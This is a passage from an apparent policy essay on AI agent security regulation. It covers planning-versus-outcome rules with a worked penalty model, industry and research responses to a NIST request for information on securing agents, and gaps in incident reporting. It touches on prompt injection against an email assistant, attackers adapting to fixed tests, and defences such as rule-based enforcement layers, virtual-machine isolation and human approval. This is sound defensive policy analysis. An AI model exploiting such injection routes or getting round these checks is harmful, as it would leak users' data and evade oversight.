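The comparison with food is limited because attackers, unlike bacteria, can learn what the regulations require. If a law prescribed a particular set of hostile emails as the test, attackers would know which ones every firm had prepared for. This counts against both fixed tests and fixed methods, and is a further reason to require companies to keep searching for new attacks.

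Management-based rules also have a weakness, because a company may write a plan and then ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer analyse this with a simple model in which C is the cost of making a plan and M is the company's gain from carrying it out, which the company learns only by planning. A company plans voluntarily if its expected gain, E(M), is greater than C. It then carries out the plan voluntarily if M turns out to be positive.

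Suppose the email firm could study its possible leaks for $10,000 but expects to gain only $6,000 from fixing them. Without a rule, it won't do the study. If the study would reveal fixes worth $15,000 to the firm, requiring the study is enough, because the firm will then make the fixes for its own benefit. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this idea by requiring large users to plan reductions but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

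Now suppose the study reveals a fix that would leave the firm $20,000 worse off but save its customers $100,000. The firm will make the fix only if the expected penalty for not doing so is more than $20,000. If inspectors would notice a missing fix 5% of the time, the fine has to be above $400,000. A rule that punished firms only for ignoring problems they had found could backfire, because a firm could avoid the penalty by not looking. An AI security rule should therefore require firms to search for weaknesses as well as repair them, and inspectors need to see the results of the search.

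### What companies and researchers told NIST

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the answers to NIST's request for advice on securing agents. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that worries about security are holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

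They agreed much less about what the guidance should contain. The positions below come from the summary by Wallsten and Oh Lam.

The most common request was to extend existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, all asked for this. In practice, extending the frameworks means adding more overlays, and therefore more defence requirements.

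Perplexity, CrowdStrike, the software company Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, wanted at least one layer of protection that sits outside the model and follows fixed rules. The email firm's approval check is an example. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, went further and recommended isolating agents in virtual machines, arguing that containers are weaker because they share the core of the host computer's operating system. These proposals are technology-based because they specify a design.

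Many trade associations, including BSA, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association, asked for voluntary guidance that doesn't prescribe methods. ACT, which represents app developers, warned NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of a giant cloud provider. The associations' requests conflict with proposals to require a fixed enforcement layer for every agent. Such a rule is easy to check and hard to evade, but it tells companies how to build their products.

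Researchers at Princeton came closest to proposing an outcome requirement. They argued that agents in critical infrastructure need a reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, or between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000. To support 99.9% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure. Supporting 99.999% would take about 300,000. Running 3,000 tasks is practical for many products. But reliability in ordinary tasks doesn't measure resistance to an attacker, who can look for the one task in 100,000 that fails.

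Google asked for benchmarks made for agents. CSET, the Partnership on AI and the monitoring company Splunk pointed out that standards for logging what agents do are still underdeveloped. This makes outcome requirements harder to apply, because the law office can't count harmful actions that its assistant didn't log.

Other respondents wanted the requirements to depend on what is at stake. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, described an agent that renews a $1 million contract without anyone checking it. Like ServiceNow and Okta, it favoured more human oversight for more consequential actions. Under this approach, the law office and the bakery could face different requirements even if they used the same assistant.

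NIST said in its notice that the responses would inform voluntary guidelines. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that such guidelines stay voluntary in practice. A court may treat a published NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, government buyers may write it into contracts, and insurers may make it a condition of cover. If so, voluntary guidance would give the trade associations less freedom than they hope for, and NIST's choice between defences and outcomes would affect companies that never agreed to follow the guidelines.

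### Why the institutions have not agreed on a standard

The bodies that write guidance have different jobs. NIST advises, the European Union makes law, ETSI writes standards that companies can adopt, and OWASP publishes free advice for software developers. Legislators need wording that will last for years, which helps explain why the EU's law uses the word "appropriate", while engineers want a list of attacks they can test for now.

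Companies then have to translate between them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its existing practices fit a Californian law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. Van der Veer told Goldman that aligning the standards would give practitioners a coherent path, and the MOSAIC project is an attempt to do so. Agreement on terms would make the translation easier, but legislators would still have to decide whether to demand a result that nobody can yet measure.

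Many of the organisations that know the most also have something to sell. Most of b3's developers worked for a company that sells protection for AI systems, and OpenAI judges its own models against its own thresholds. Wallsten and Oh Lam describe the same problem in the responses to NIST. Many respondents want each agent to have a verifiable digital identity, and several are promoting their own technology as the basis for it. Whichever design NIST chose would become the default, giving its provider a lasting advantage.

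Commercial interest gives each company a reason to prefer the measure on which its own product does well, and little reason to accept one proposed by a rival. The proposals may still be right. An identity company, for example, may know best how agents should prove who they are. Wallsten and Oh Lam also think no single company could dominate the process at present, because the respondents come from many parts of the industry.

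A third cause is the shortage of shared reports about what goes wrong. Ordinary software has the CVE catalogue, and Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked NIST for something similar for AI. Such a catalogue would need a way to describe weaknesses that can't be traced to a particular line of code. It would also need to record the set-up, because a prompt injection that works on the email assistant may fail on the same model with different tools.

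Even the definition of an incident is unsettled. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the federal information security law and NIST's guide to handling incidents don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. When the email assistant sends one Smith's letter to the other, nobody has broken in and no program has exceeded its permissions. One company might record this as a security incident and another as an ordinary mistake, which would make the first company appear less secure.

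Organisations are also deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their plans for incidents, according to a summary by Robert Saul in the programme for an event on AI incidents (NIST, 2026). Saul runs a team at AWS that helps customers respond to attacks. A company without a plan is less likely to collect the records needed for a useful report.

Shared reports would help most to estimate quantities that tests can't measure. If 500 law offices used the assistant and reported 20 leaks in a year, insurers could start from an annual rate of 4% per office. They would have to adjust it for unnoticed leaks. If exercises showed that the offices detect only one leak in three, the real number would be nearer 60, or 12%. If the reports also recorded causes, researchers could compare offices that require approval for every message with offices that don't, and begin to find out which defences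 are worth requiring.

An organization that looks hard for leaks and reports them honestly will seem less secure than one that never looks, so organizations have an incentive not to look. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't require them to publish the reports, and it doesn't cover a small firm that builds an email assistant on someone else's model.
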